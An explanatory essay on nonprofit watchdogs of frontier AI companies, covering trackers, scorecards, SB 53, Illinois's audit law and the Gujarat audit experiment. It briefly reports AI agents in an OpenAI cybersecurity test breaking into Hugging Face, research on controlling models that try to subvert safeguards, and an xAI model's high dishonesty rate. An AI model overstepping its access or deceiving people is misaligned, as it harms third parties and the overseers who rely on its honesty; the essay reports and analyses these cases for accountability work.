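# Donor-funded watchdogs of AI companies: trackers, scorecards, whistleblower support and legal challenges

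## What adversarial scrutiny of an AI company is, and who does it

Several small nonprofits examine AI companies without the companies' permission, and perhaps against their wishes. They focus on the firms that build the most capable ("frontier") models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some compare a company's promises with its conduct. Others grade safety practices, advise employees who want to report wrongdoing, or intervene when a company changes its legal structure.

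Adversarial scrutiny is an examination that a company did not commission and may wish to prevent. The company cannot veto publication or end the work by withdrawing access. A watchdog is a nongovernmental group whose main work is this kind of scrutiny. A consent-based evaluator, by contrast, is an outside body that tests a company's models or practices with access that the company grants and can take back. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and investigates how they misbehave, mostly works this way.

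Existing auditing terms are not much help in drawing this line, because the same nonprofit can be an external auditor, a third-party auditor or no auditor, depending on the paper. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) calls an auditor external if it has no contract with the company it examines. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an auditor external if the company hires it, and counts journalists and unhired nonprofits as "third-party" auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) reserves "third-party audit" for audits by outsiders engaged to do them, and notes that the work of nonprofits and journalists is not conventionally treated as auditing.

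*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the three marks. It asks whether evaluators can choose targets without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue their work across model releases, and test adversarially without risking their access. Because it covers technical testing in Africa and by government AI safety institutes, it also requires evaluators to be able to run and repeat their tests, which takes computing power and access to models. It counts a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, but a provider's free credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. A watchdog that mostly reads documents needs very little of this infrastructure, which is largely why it can meet these criteria.

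### Hard cases

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, work on its premises for a total of six days. METR's resulting *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged, so a group limited to OpenAI's published documents could not have produced it.

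OpenAI set the dates that METR's analysis covered, and the two agreed to exclude the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement, and it limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR could request data but could not retrieve it directly from OpenAI's systems, and it could not query the main model involved. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models) for the analysis.

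It is debatable whether OpenAI "commissioned" the investigation, since it invited the investigators but did not pay them. The evaluation did depend on OpenAI's consent. Nearly all the evidence was non-public, so the right to redact non-public information amounted to a partial veto, and OpenAI could have ended the work by not inviting METR back. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with companies and that it knew a harsh report might discourage firms from inviting outsiders again. It says these considerations affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

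*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* seems more independent than a commenter on its LessWrong posting allowed in arguing that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense." METR stated that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. OpenAI also brought the investigators back twice, the second time with a much fuller set of transcripts after METR had pointed out gaps. But METR had no means of continuing the investigation or publishing the evidence against OpenAI's will. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the investigators' access, and called for mandatory independent audits. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to have more access than it got, so that they can run the models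 involved and analyze training data after serious incidents.

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR let the participating companies approve which non-public evidence it disclosed, but gave them no editorial control. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), assessors generally work under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can substantially influence timing, scope and publication. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' own industry body, says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate," and the members judge what is appropriate.

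An auditor that the company must hire by law is a harder case, but on balance it falls outside adversarial scrutiny because the company still commissions the work. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires independent audits. Birhane and colleagues class these auditors as internal because they have a contract with the platform, which often selects and pays them. A statute can stop a company from cancelling an audit or suppressing the report, but a company that picks its own auditor can still look for a lenient one, which is why Brundage and colleagues want standardized terms of engagement. This reasoning would not exclude an auditor that a public agency chose and paid.

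A journalist who investigates a company through documents and sources is doing adversarial scrutiny. But a newsroom is not a watchdog in the narrow sense, because it mostly does other work. The parts of a story that depend on company-approved visits or interviews are consent-based, like any other access.

Short sellers are investors who borrow a company's shares, sell them, and profit if the price falls before they have to buy them back. Some publish damaging research on the companies they bet against. The target did not order the research and cannot stop it, so it has all three marks, but its author also has an obvious financial reason to make the target look bad. A rival's lawsuit is similar. Elon Musk, whose own AI company competes with OpenAI, has sued OpenAI. In a suit like his, a court can order the defendant to hand over internal emails and to testify, which can reveal information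 that isn't in public documents. But the scrutiny stops if the plaintiff settles, so the defendant may be able to end it by paying for a settlement.

As these last two cases show, the definition covers only the examiner's relationship to the company, not the examiner's motives or accuracy. An invited evaluator may well be right where a hostile one is wrong.

### What there is to check

Scrutinizing a company requires a standard to hold it to, and AI companies have written most of the standards themselves. Some are voluntary commitments, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. Among other things, the companies agreed to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted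 twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025.

Under a typical policy, the company names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help a novice produce a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It then tests its models to see whether they are approaching a threshold. If a model is getting close, the company tightens security around the model's weights (the numerical parameters, which a thief could copy) and restricts what users can get the model to do. If these safeguards are not ready, it holds back the release or halts development. By METR's count, all twelve policies included safeguards on deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

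The wording of a company's framework determines how much an outsider can check. The version of xAI's framework that METR examined outlined thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize," which commits it to nothing that an outsider could show it had broken. OpenAI made a firmer commitment not to deploy a model that reached its "High" threshold until it had sufficiently minimized the associated risks. An outsider can check whether the safeguards exist, but OpenAI judges whether they are sufficient.

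A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a company publishes with a new model to report the tests it ran, their results and the safeguards it applied. Much of a watchdog's work is comparing the card for each release with the framework, which sets the company's standing rules.

Since January 2026 a California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has put legal force behind some of these documents. Everyone calls it SB 53, after its number in the state senate. Under the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large" one also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, affiliates included. The main duties of a large developer are these:

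- It must write and publish a framework for catastrophic risk, and then comply with it. A catastrophic risk is roughly one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- It must review the framework every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
- When it deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. A system card that contains this information will do.
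- It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them.

The law largely lets developers decide what goes in their frameworks, so a company with a vague framework has fewer specific commitments to break than a company with a precise one. Tyler Johnston, who founded a watchdog called the Midas Project, told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*) that the companies choose the rules and the law obliges them to follow through. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has not followed its own rules; OpenAI says it is confident that it complies.

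A large developer that fails to follow its own framework, or fails to publish or report what the law requires, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to materially false or misleading statements, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the final text. The Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft describes annual third-party audits starting in 2030, but the final law left these out, according to the law firm Steptoe in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

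That omission leaves room for watchdogs, though the statute gives them few tools. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a nonprofit that finds a breach has to persuade the Attorney General to act. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state, but the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, along with companies' summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Companies may also redact what they publish for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

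### Four kinds of work

Trackers keep a public record of what companies promised and what they did. The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker, for example, follows the commitments companies made in May 2024. Scorecards turn evidence about safety practice into grades or scores that rank companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes one, as does SaferAI, which rates how companies manage risk. Whistleblower support organizations, such as the AI Whistleblower Initiative and The Signals Network, help insiders before and after they report a concern. SB 53 also protects some of those insiders.

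Legal intervention means using courts, or the officials who supervise charities and corporations, to contest what a company does. Not For Private Gain (2026) tracks the agreements that the attorneys general of California and Delaware reached with OpenAI when they let it restructure. Encode, an advocacy group listed in the table below, has filed an amicus brief (a written argument to a court from someone who is not a party to the case). Encode also sponsored SB 53, the law that others now check companies against.

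| Kind of work | Groups | What they produce | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trackers | The Midas Project | Records of promises set against conduct; reports of apparent breaches | Public documents: frameworks, system cards, company statements |
| Scorecards | Future of Life Institute; SaferAI | Grades or scores for each company | Public documents, plus answers that companies choose to give |
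| Whistleblower support | AI Whistleblower Initiative; The Signals Network | Advice and practical help for insiders, most of it confidential | What insiders know and may lawfully share |
| Legal intervention | Not For Private Gain; Encode | Letters to attorneys general; amicus briefs | Court records, corporate filings, published agreements |

The last column matters most for judging the results. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information, which rarely shows the precise conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They expect the problem to grow, partly because companies may use their most dangerous systems only internally, where outsiders can't test them. Their paper argues for audits with deep access, and some of its co-authors work for METR and other evaluators that would presumably carry out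 such audits, but the observation holds despite that interest. A tracker can establish that a system card lacks a required assessment, but usually not whether the company skipped the assessment or kept it private.

Insiders and court records can sometimes fill that gap. But an employee has to decide to speak, and a court releases internal documents only when somebody with standing (the legal right to bring the claim) has sued and the case has got far enough. An amicus can argue from the record but generally cannot demand new evidence. Watchdogs also face risks. Birhane and colleagues note that auditors without a contract often lack legal protection, and can face corporate retaliation and attacks on their methods once they publish.

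## The argument that only donors will pay, premise by premise

Some funders and watchdogs hold that philanthropy has to pay for adversarial scrutiny of AI companies because nobody else will. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The benefits spread over the whole public, and people who do not pay get them anyway.
2. The companies will not pay, or their payment would spoil the work.
3. Governments will not fund it enough, soon enough or independently enough.
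4. No other buyer exists.

So donors pay or nobody does.

People who make this argument usually state only part of it. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, comes close to stating premises 1 and 4. It says that there is often "little commercial incentive" to produce public data about frontier models, and that Epoch AI, a research group Coefficient Giving funds, has helped fill the gap. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, by another grantmaker, the ARM Fund, concentrates on premise 2. Written after the leading companies had announced $10 million for outside safety research, it argues that independent money is still necessary because companies may play down catastrophic risks to promote their products. *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, in the Chronicle of Philanthropy,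 describes a new role for donors in "the research and safeguards the corporate world won't touch." Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told prospective donors in 2024 that almost nobody else was running campaigns like his on catastrophic AI risks.

The two grantmakers recruit donors and Johnston was raising money, so all three had an incentive to believe that donations were essential. Coefficient Giving argues that the field needs more donors, not that only donors will pay, and several of its success stories are about work that governments later took up.

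### Premise 1: everyone benefits, whether or not they pay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs $300,000 a year to check whether a developer has installed the safeguards it promised, and that the check lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected saving is $1 million a year, more than three times the cost. If ten million people share that saving equally, each gains 10 cents a year.

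They would all be better off if each paid 3 cents. But someone who keeps the 3 cents gets the same protection as everyone else, and one person's 3 cents will make no difference to whether the check happens. So each person has a reason to let the others pay. Collecting such small sums would also cost more than it raised.

Suppose instead that a single insurer would bear 40 percent of the damage. Its share of the expected saving would be $400,000, so it could pay for the whole check and still come out $100,000 ahead, and everyone else would get the protection free. An insurer that bore only 20 percent would gain $200,000 and would not pay alone, though two of them could split the bill and each come out ahead. So premise 1 establishes only that the public will not pay piecemeal for something it gets anyway. A party with a large enough stake might still pay for everybody, and premise 4 concerns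 whether such a party exists.

A donor in this example gains 10 cents like anyone else, and pays because it cares about the other people's 10 cents. But each donor would prefer that another donor paid, so if premise 1 is right, we should expect philanthropy to underfund the work too. Coefficient Giving thinks it does, and estimates that philanthropic money for climate in 2023 was about twenty times what AI safety received in 2024. That comparison shows that AI safety is a small field, but not how large it should be.

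The premise also fits some kinds of watchdog work better than others. A tracker could in principle sell its findings only to subscribers, but this would reduce the pressure on companies, much of which comes from publicity. A whistleblower benefits personally from advice and might pay for it, as people pay lawyers for other things. But the fee would reflect what the advice is worth to the whistleblower, and most of the value of a disclosure may go to people who never hear about the consultation.

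### Premise 2: company money spoils the work

This premise is partly true by definition, since scrutiny that a company commissions is not adversarial. It is more useful to ask whether company-paid scrutiny could do the same job, because if so, donors could save their money.

Companies do pay for some outside work. According to the ARM Fund, the companies' $10 million went mainly to red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and to tests for dangerous capabilities, both of which the companies already favored. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported an Illinois bill that requires them to hire auditors, as CBS News reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The first half of the premise, that companies will not pay, is therefore too strong, and the case for the premise depends on the second half, that payment corrupts the result.

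#### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on that comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit. The plant chose and paid the auditor, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure emissions, and report the readings to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to have technical qualifications and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification.

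Nobody involved trusted the results. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300. Properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors who charged so little were presumably skipping some measurements.

The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and placed about half of them, at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

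- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 percent of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

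Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants still under the old rules. Auditors there had reported 7 percent of plants above the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the re-measurements showed 59 percent above it. About 73 percent of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19 percent of the re-measurements. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance with the standard.

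The new rules cut these false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39 percent of particulate readings as just under the limit, while the colleges found 14 percent in that range.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. Better auditors signing up for the better-paid scheme can't explain this difference, which makes the result much more convincing.

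The plants then cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the researchers' network J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28 percent for air and water pollutants together, but in the researchers' paper the fall in air pollution alone is not statistically significant. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the 0.21 estimate. It shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme 1 percent of readings, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Compliance barely improved because the cuts came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which were far above the limit and whose owners had the most to fear from the regulator.

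Duflo and colleagues changed several things together, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of who paid the auditors from the effect of who chose them. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, a central pool without random assignment would still let a plant shop for a lenient auditor. They introduced only the accuracy bonus separately, and reported pollution jumped when they did. This suggests the bonus helped, although they did not randomize its timing.

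Gujarat's later policy counts against the premise. The regulator approved a permanent version in 2012 and put it into effect in 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a nonprofit that helped pay for the research. Software now assigns the auditors at random, and J-PAL reports that the plants pay for the audits again, at a fixed cost. The audited company therefore funds the audit without choosing the auditor. The experiment tested payment from a central pool, so it doesn't prove that this cheaper arrangement works as well. Still, if the main problem was that auditors had to please the plants to be hired, taking away the plants' choice deals with most of it.

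#### Credit ratings

The bond market still uses the arrangement that Gujarat abandoned. Under issuer-pays, the company that sells a bond chooses and pays the agency that rates it, and investors rely on the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of its effects. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that two agencies gave to the same companies, one agency paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, securities built from bundles of loans. The agency's surveillance team judged them more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the difference predicted later downgrades. Neither study was an experiment, but their findings agree with those from Gujarat.

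Reformers in the United States have mostly let companies keep choosing and paying the firms that audit or rate them. A 2002 law put the auditors of public companies under an oversight board, but Congress did not require companies to rotate auditors, which three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had recommended. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, but clients still chose the agency. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

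#### How far this carries over to AI

An AI version of Gujarat's scheme would need a public body that could assign auditors to companies and make the companies pay, and a watchdog has neither power. The scheme would also need results that a second team could re-measure. At a chimney, that team can take another reading and compare it with a legal limit. But whether OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently" reduce a risk is a judgment on which two honest auditors could differ, so a bonus for accuracy would be hard to design.

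Random assignment would also protect less in AI, because auditors would be drawn from a very short list. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment and several hundred plants for them to audit. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, and some of the people best qualified to audit them, such as METR's staff, rely on the companies' goodwill for other work.

Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of them lost their water or electricity at least once as a penalty. Honest reports changed the plants' behavior because their operators expected the reports to have consequences.

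The premise is still wrong as stated. Company money undermines scrutiny when the company decides who receives it and whether they will get more. A compulsory fee on companies, with the proceeds distributed by someone else, would avoid much of this problem, but only a government could impose one.

### Premise 3: governments will not do enough

Coefficient Giving's record suggests that governments sometimes take over what donors start. The funder paid for Cybench, a test of models' hacking ability that evaluators now use before models are released, and supported early work at Redwood Research on keeping control of models that try to subvert their safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute now does similar work, so donors may just be the first to pay. But both examples are technical research that AI companies have little reason to resist, which makes them weaker evidence about whether a government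 would take over a public list of a company's broken promises.

#### Illinois's mandatory audits

Illinois has gone furthest. On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made it the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks. The auditor must report the findings, assess the developer's internal controls and recommend improvements.

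The law protects the auditor's independence in some respects. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes detailed requirements on competence and conflicts of interest. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster) explains that the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result and that neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The exception, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, is the audit fee. The developer chooses the auditor and pays that fee, so on the two points that mattered most in Gujarat, Illinois resembles the system that failed more than the one that replaced it.

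| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the pay depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Whatever plant and auditor agree |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Flat fee, then accuracy |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Software, at random | The plant | Fixed in advance |
| Illinois from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Anything except the result |

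The ban on result-based pay prevents a company from buying a clean report outright, but the company can still hire a different auditor next year. Duflo and colleagues think this was part of the problem in Gujarat, where a reputation for leniency helped an auditor win its next job. Illinois may do better because its reports will be public, whereas Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that barely read their reports. An accounting firm with other clients also has a reputation to protect.

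But the public will see only part of each report. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also get a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions, for reasons such as trade secrets and cybersecurity, and DLA Piper finds nothing in the law that explicitly gives any state body a right to the full version.

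The audits are also narrow. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that they test whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate. The Midas Project does similar work from public documents, but auditors can see inside the company. If the audits are good, some donor-funded tracking will become redundant in 2028. Trackers might then do more good by comparing the published audits with the companies' other disclosures and identifying auditors that never find problems.

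Industry groups opposed the requirement. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, CBS News reported. Other trade groups called the rule premature because no certified auditors or agreed methods existed. The NYU Stern Center replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to create them and that the law will speed this up. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, expects both specialist firms and the large accounting firms to conduct the audits. The worry about subjectivity seems sound to the extent that frameworks are vague, but it supports making frameworks precise at least as much as it supports rejecting audits. It also applies to any donor-funded scorecard.

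Illinois is the only one of the three states with frontier AI laws to require audits, and how that happened supports the premise somewhat. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement but lost it in months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center. California's final law doesn't require audits either. At the signing, Pritzker accused many in Washington of being "captive to special interests," as quoted in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). He has political opponents in Washington, so his word doesn't settle the matter.

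More may follow. DLA Piper describes a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license and oversee the bodies that audit frontier developers, and a Virginia law that orders officials to study a similar system. Federal licensing would improve on Illinois's approach because auditors would answer to the government as well as to their clients. Under the draft, though, developers would still hire their own auditors.

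#### Voluntary schemes and official investigations

In September 2026 the companies also accepted two kinds of outside checking that no law required. Six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. According to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026), Anthropic had earlier committed to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match this. Embedded evaluators could learn things that watchdogs can't find in a system card, but they could work only with the company's consent.

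*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026) reported that an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry. Taxpayers fund this adversarial scrutiny, which makes it a direct counterexample to the idea that only donors pay for it. Government scrutiny has different limits. The agency pursues possible violations of the laws it enforces, it may close a case without publishing what it learned, and its priorities can change with the administration.

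Other officials mostly act on scrutiny by outsiders. Senator Blumenthal's questions to OpenAI followed METR and Redwood's visit, and the Midas Project went through OpenAI's documents and alleged a breach of SB 53. In cases like these, the state uses a watchdog's work without paying for it. A watchdog may welcome this, since enforcement is one of the few ways its findings can have consequences for a company. Stronger enforcement would therefore raise the value of donor-funded work, at least until agencies hired enough staff to investigate companies themselves.

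#### Could governments fund the rest?

Governments can run scorecards themselves. According to J-PAL, the Indian state of Maharashtra launched a program in 2017 that rates large factories from one to five stars using official emissions tests and publishes the ratings. Pilot results suggested that a public rating made a plant more likely to receive a legally actionable notice. Governments also pay for independent research that embarrasses regulated firms. The US National Science Foundation helped fund the Gujarat experiment, although the firms involved were in India, far from US politicians.

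So premise 3 is a prediction about politics that could prove wrong within a few years, though it is still fairly accurate for the United States in October 2026. The FTC has the required independence but doesn't have to publish a running account of what each company has done. The Illinois audits will produce something similar from 2028, but the companies will pick the auditors.

### Premise 4: there is no other buyer

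This premise is the weakest because it is a claim that something doesn't exist, so a single counterexample would refute it. Several potential funders already pay for adversarial scrutiny in other industries.

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, tests products, which manufacturers cannot stop it from doing, and earns much of its income from members who subscribe. Members pay because the information helps them personally. Someone who reads that a washing machine breaks down can buy a different one. Subscriptions could also fund tests of how well chatbots protect private data or how often they give bad medical advice. They would work less well for catastrophic risk, because if one company's model helps somebody build a weapon, people who chose a rival's chatbot are no safer than those who didn't. Members might support such work out of public spirit, but they would then effectively be donors.

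News organizations pay reporters to investigate AI companies and can sell the results to their audience. They do best with events, such as a leak, a resignation or a hacked company. Most weeks, by contrast, a tracker would report only that a company had updated a document and changed little. Few readers would pay for that, but someone has to keep the earlier versions to notice when a promise disappears. A reporter can then turn the tracker's finding into a story at little cost, so newsrooms and trackers complement each other.

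Investors have a stake in whether a company is hiding a danger, and they sometimes pay for independent judgments, as they do with the investor-paid rating agency in Strobl and Xia's comparison. But they stand to lose much less than the public does. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a company is worth $50 billion and an accident would do $500 billion of damage. The shareholders can lose no more than $50 billion, so preventing the accident is worth at most a tenth as much to them as to everyone together. They'd also want the research before other investors saw it. Short sellers publish what they find, but only about companies whose shares they can borrow.

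Insurers are the most promising candidate. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes the results whether or not the makers like them. This scrutiny is adversarial and benefits the public, and donors don't have to pay for it. As in the invented example under premise 1, a few parties with large stakes found it worthwhile to protect everyone.

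Car insurers, however, pay claims every day, so they know what crashes cost and soon see the savings from safer cars. An AI catastrophe may happen once or never. An insurer can also limit its exposure by capping payouts or excluding AI from the policy, and either is cheaper than funding an institute. If it wants to examine a developer that has applied for cover, it can ask the developer for information, but this depends on the developer's consent and the answers will probably stay confidential. Insurers seem more likely to pay for scrutiny of common, moderate harms, such as AI agents that delete customers' files, than of the disasters that most worry the watchdogs.

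Contingency-fee lawyers take a share of what their clients win, so clients need no money up front and the defendant ends up paying. The lawyers can also force a company to hand over documents. But they need a client whom the company has harmed in a way the law recognizes, with enough money at stake to justify the effort. A company that quietly drops a safety promise has usually not injured anyone yet. Illinois legislators also amended SB 315 to specify that it gives private citizens no right to sue, CBS News reported. Cash awards for whistleblowers could give lawyers a different reason to take such cases.

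Rivals have money, expertise and a motive, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that one of them will spend heavily. But they have no reason to examine every company evenly, and a rival may keep quiet about practices it shares with the company it is criticizing.

The Midas Project got through its first months on less than $25,000 and unpaid help. Volunteers donate their time, so this doesn't contradict the argument's conclusion, but it shows that the early stages can be very cheap.

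### The claim that survives

The original conclusion, that donors pay or nobody does, is false, because the FTC is investigating AI companies with public money, newsrooms do it with subscribers' money, and Musk has done it with his own. But for now, only donors are likely to pay for continuous, public checks on AI companies, done by examiners the companies did not choose, for dangers that fall mostly on people who are neither customers nor investors.

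Each part of that description rules out someone. Reporters and lawyers do not work continuously on the same documents. Investors and insurers have little reason to publish. Illinois's auditors will depend on the developers for their jobs, and subscribers have little to gain personally from knowing about a danger they cannot avoid by choosing what to buy.

The claim depends on current institutions and could stop being true. That would most likely happen if a state or Congress copied Gujarat by charging developers a compulsory fee and having an agency assign the auditors. Donors would then have a good reason to spend less on basic tracking, but they might not want to stop altogether, since it took outsiders with research grants to measure how badly Gujarat's official audits were failing.

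It also doesn't follow that donors will pay. Johnston told his prospective donors that some institutional funders had found the Midas Project hard to support because it was so adversarial. If those funders stay away and no government steps in, much of this work may go unfunded, as the "or nobody does" in the original conclusion allows.

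## Commitment trackers: checking companies against their own promises

In *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum called the Seoul commitments of May 2024 close to the best one could hope for, but complained that hardly anyone looked at what companies' existing safety policies contained or whether the companies followed them. Commitment trackers try to check both.

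### How a tracker works

Building a tracker starts with recording the exact text and date of a promise, because companies revise their policies. The next step is to split the text into parts that someone can check separately. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for eight commitments that AI companies first made in 2023. One commitment included "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children," which the paper turns into four yes-or-no questions, one for each item.

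"Does the company empower its trust and safety team?" is still too vague to answer, so the author also has to decide what evidence would count. Wang and colleagues awarded the point if a company publicly identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. It's best to settle such rules before looking at the companies. Wang and colleagues refined theirs whenever their scorers disagreed, which is understandable but lets the evidence influence the standard.

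The author also needs dated copies of the documents, since companies often take pages down or bury them in a website. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* collection has automated this since November 2025, checking 56 documents from 12 AI services twice a day. Software can show which words changed, but a person has to judge whether the change matters. The collection mainly covers rules for using AI products. The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard covers safety policies, listing changes to them and apparent violations.

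After gathering the documents, the author marks each part of the promise, gives a reason and a source for each mark, and asks the company to respond. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an exchange between the Midas Project and Google that shows why a reply is useful. In February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance," so the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

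A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had run additional safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model. This is plausible but unproven, though Google is now on record with a specific account that later evidence could support or contradict.

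The last step is ongoing. If the company later fixes a failure or edits the promise, the author should add the change and its date without erasing the old entry.

### Broken, unfulfilled, vague and rewritten promises

xAI's August 2025 framework barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. Her reply addresses the risk, but whether xAI broke its commitment depends on the framework's wording. If the framework made no exception for coding models, xAI broke its rule, even if it had a good reason to want an exception.

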